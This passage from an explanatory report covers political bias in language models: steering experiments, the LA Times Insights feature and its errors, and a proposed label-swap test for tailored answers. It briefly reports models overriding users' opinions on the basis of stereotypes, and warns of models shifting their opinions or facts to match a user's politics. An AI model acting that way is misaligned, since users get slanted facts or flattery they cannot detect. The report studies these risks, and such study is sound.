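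Steering along this direction worked less well for simulated votes. Zhang asked the models whether a liberal voter would choose Joe Biden or Donald Trump, and asked the same about a conservative voter. For the liberal, the models almost always answered Biden, however strongly Zhang steered them. For the conservative, Llama-3.1 responded as expected, Qwen hardly changed, and Llama-2 became more likely to answer Biden when steered right. Zhang concludes that voting may depend on partly separate representations. A simpler explanation is that the prompt already stated the voter's politics, so steering could change little.

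The study by Xia and colleagues described earlier found that a model's hidden states reflect the ideology of a text, but information can be present there without affecting the output. Zhang's interventions add evidence of causation by showing that changing the model's internal numbers can change a label or a rewrite. They don't show that this happens in an ordinary conversation, where nobody changes those numbers directly. A user's choice of words might move them much less, in another direction or not at all.

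To test whether a hint changes the answer through the model's representation of politics, a researcher could measure how far the hint moves the model along the political direction, then cancel only that movement. If the answer returned to what it was without the hint, the hint had probably worked through that representation.

### The Los Angeles Times's Insights

The Los Angeles Times feature Insights combines a political label with AI-generated text. The newspaper developed it with the AI companies Particle and Perplexity, according to Deseret News (2025). Readers who click a button on an opinion article see a label such as "Center Left", a summary of the article and some opposing views. The newspaper's owner, Soon-Shiong (2025), announced the feature in *A letter to readers*. He presents it as a way to see more perspectives and notes that the editorial staff don't create the analysis.

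Matt K. Lewis calls himself a Reagan Republican, but his column criticising the Trump administration got the label "center-left". He told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Click2Houston, that he found the counterpoints fair. The label amused him, and he attributed it to his criticism of Trump.

Suppose the software passed its label to a second prompt asking for views from the other side of the spectrum. The label "center-left" would produce arguments from the right, such as the one readers actually saw, which defended limits on birthright citizenship and refugee admissions as protection for American workers. "Center-right" would describe Lewis better, but it would produce arguments from the left, so readers might get a second criticism of the administration and no defence of it. An accurate label for the author can therefore lead to a useless counterargument, because a counterargument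 should oppose the column's stance, which may differ from its author's general ideology.

It isn't known whether the label in Insights influences the opposing views, because neither the owner's letter nor the feature's page explains this. The system could instead generate both directly from the article, in which case a wrong label would be embarrassing but wouldn't affect the opposing views.

The feature has to offer an opposing view for every article, and this led to its best-known failure. To a column by Gustavo Arellano about the Ku Klux Klan's history in Anaheim, California, Insights added that some local accounts present the Klan of the 1920s as a product of "white Protestant culture" and not as a movement driven by hate. The Decoder's *LA Times AI tool lasts just one day before generating sympathetic view* quotes the full sentence, which also described such accounts as "minimizing its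 ideological threat" and so was more critical of them than the shortened version that spread. The LA Times removed the feature from that column within hours of a reporter discovering the passage but kept it on others.

About a month after Insights launched, the Los Angeles Times' managing editor said the paper had "moved on" from the AI "bias meter" that the owner had wanted. According to an editor's note in TheWrap's *The LA Times Has 'Moved On' From AI-Driven Bias Meter*, the meter never launched and was separate from Insights. In July 2026, the newspaper's *L.A. Times Insights* page still described a feature that places articles on the political spectrum and offers different views.

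### Should a model adapt to a user's politics?

A model can have good reasons to adapt its answers to a user's politics. Someone who wants help with a speech to a conservative club needs arguments that will appeal to that audience. A user who distrusts government regulation may learn more from an explanation of carbon taxes that starts with markets. And if a model's default answers lean left, a conservative could reasonably object to getting them every time.

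The case against tailoring answers to users' politics is strongest when the model is guessing what those politics are. Users can't correct an assumption they don't know about, and it may come from a stereotype, as it did when some models overrode the left-leaning opinions of conservatives. Two people who ask the same question may also get different facts without realising it. Bernardelle and colleagues and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues warn that this could reinforce existing beliefs, but neither study tested the effect on users.

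Much of the disagreement goes away when different kinds of changes are considered separately. Users can still judge the substance for themselves if a model adapts its vocabulary, examples or a draft's intended audience, but not if it omits the other side's best evidence, even if they would prefer that. Changing the model's own opinion is the hardest to defend, because users learn nothing from an opinion that shifts to match what they already believe. A system that stores a political label for a user should let them see and delete it.

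### The label-swap test

Researchers can test whether a label or hint changes an answer by changing only that label or hint and comparing the results. For Insights, they would submit Lewis's column five times, once with each of the five labels, and compare the opposing views it generated. If those views stayed the same, the label would only be for display, but if "Center Right" brought in arguments from the left, the label would be influencing the text.

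As in *Poli-Bias*, the test needs a baseline for ordinary variation. The researcher should run each version several times in new sessions and calculate

$$E = D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}}$$

$D_{\text{different}}$ is the average difference between answers with different labels, and $D_{\text{same}}$ is the average difference between repeated answers with the same label. Suppose the measure is the share of points made in only one of two answers. If that share averages 50% with different labels and 35% with the same label, the label accounts for 15 percentage points of the difference.

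The researcher should also include a version with no label and one with an irrelevant label, such as "keen gardener", to check that the change comes from politics. A left–right score alone doesn't measure the difference well enough, because two answers can have the same score while one omits an important fact, and a shift left on some questions can cancel out a shift right on others. It's better for people to compare the facts, arguments and refusals in each answer without knowing which label produced it.

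Anyone can test whether a political label changes a model's answers by stating a different political view or swapping a contested term, but only the developer, or an auditor with access, can change a label stored inside the system. A researcher who swaps a contested term also has to check whether the swap changed the question's meaning.

A model that passes the test with one signal may fail it with another. Kimi, for example, reacted in opposite ways to groups and to opinions. Fu et al. and Macmillan-Scott et al. tested only single exchanges, but a user may drop dozens of small hints over a long conversation, so the test should also swap hints across whole conversations.
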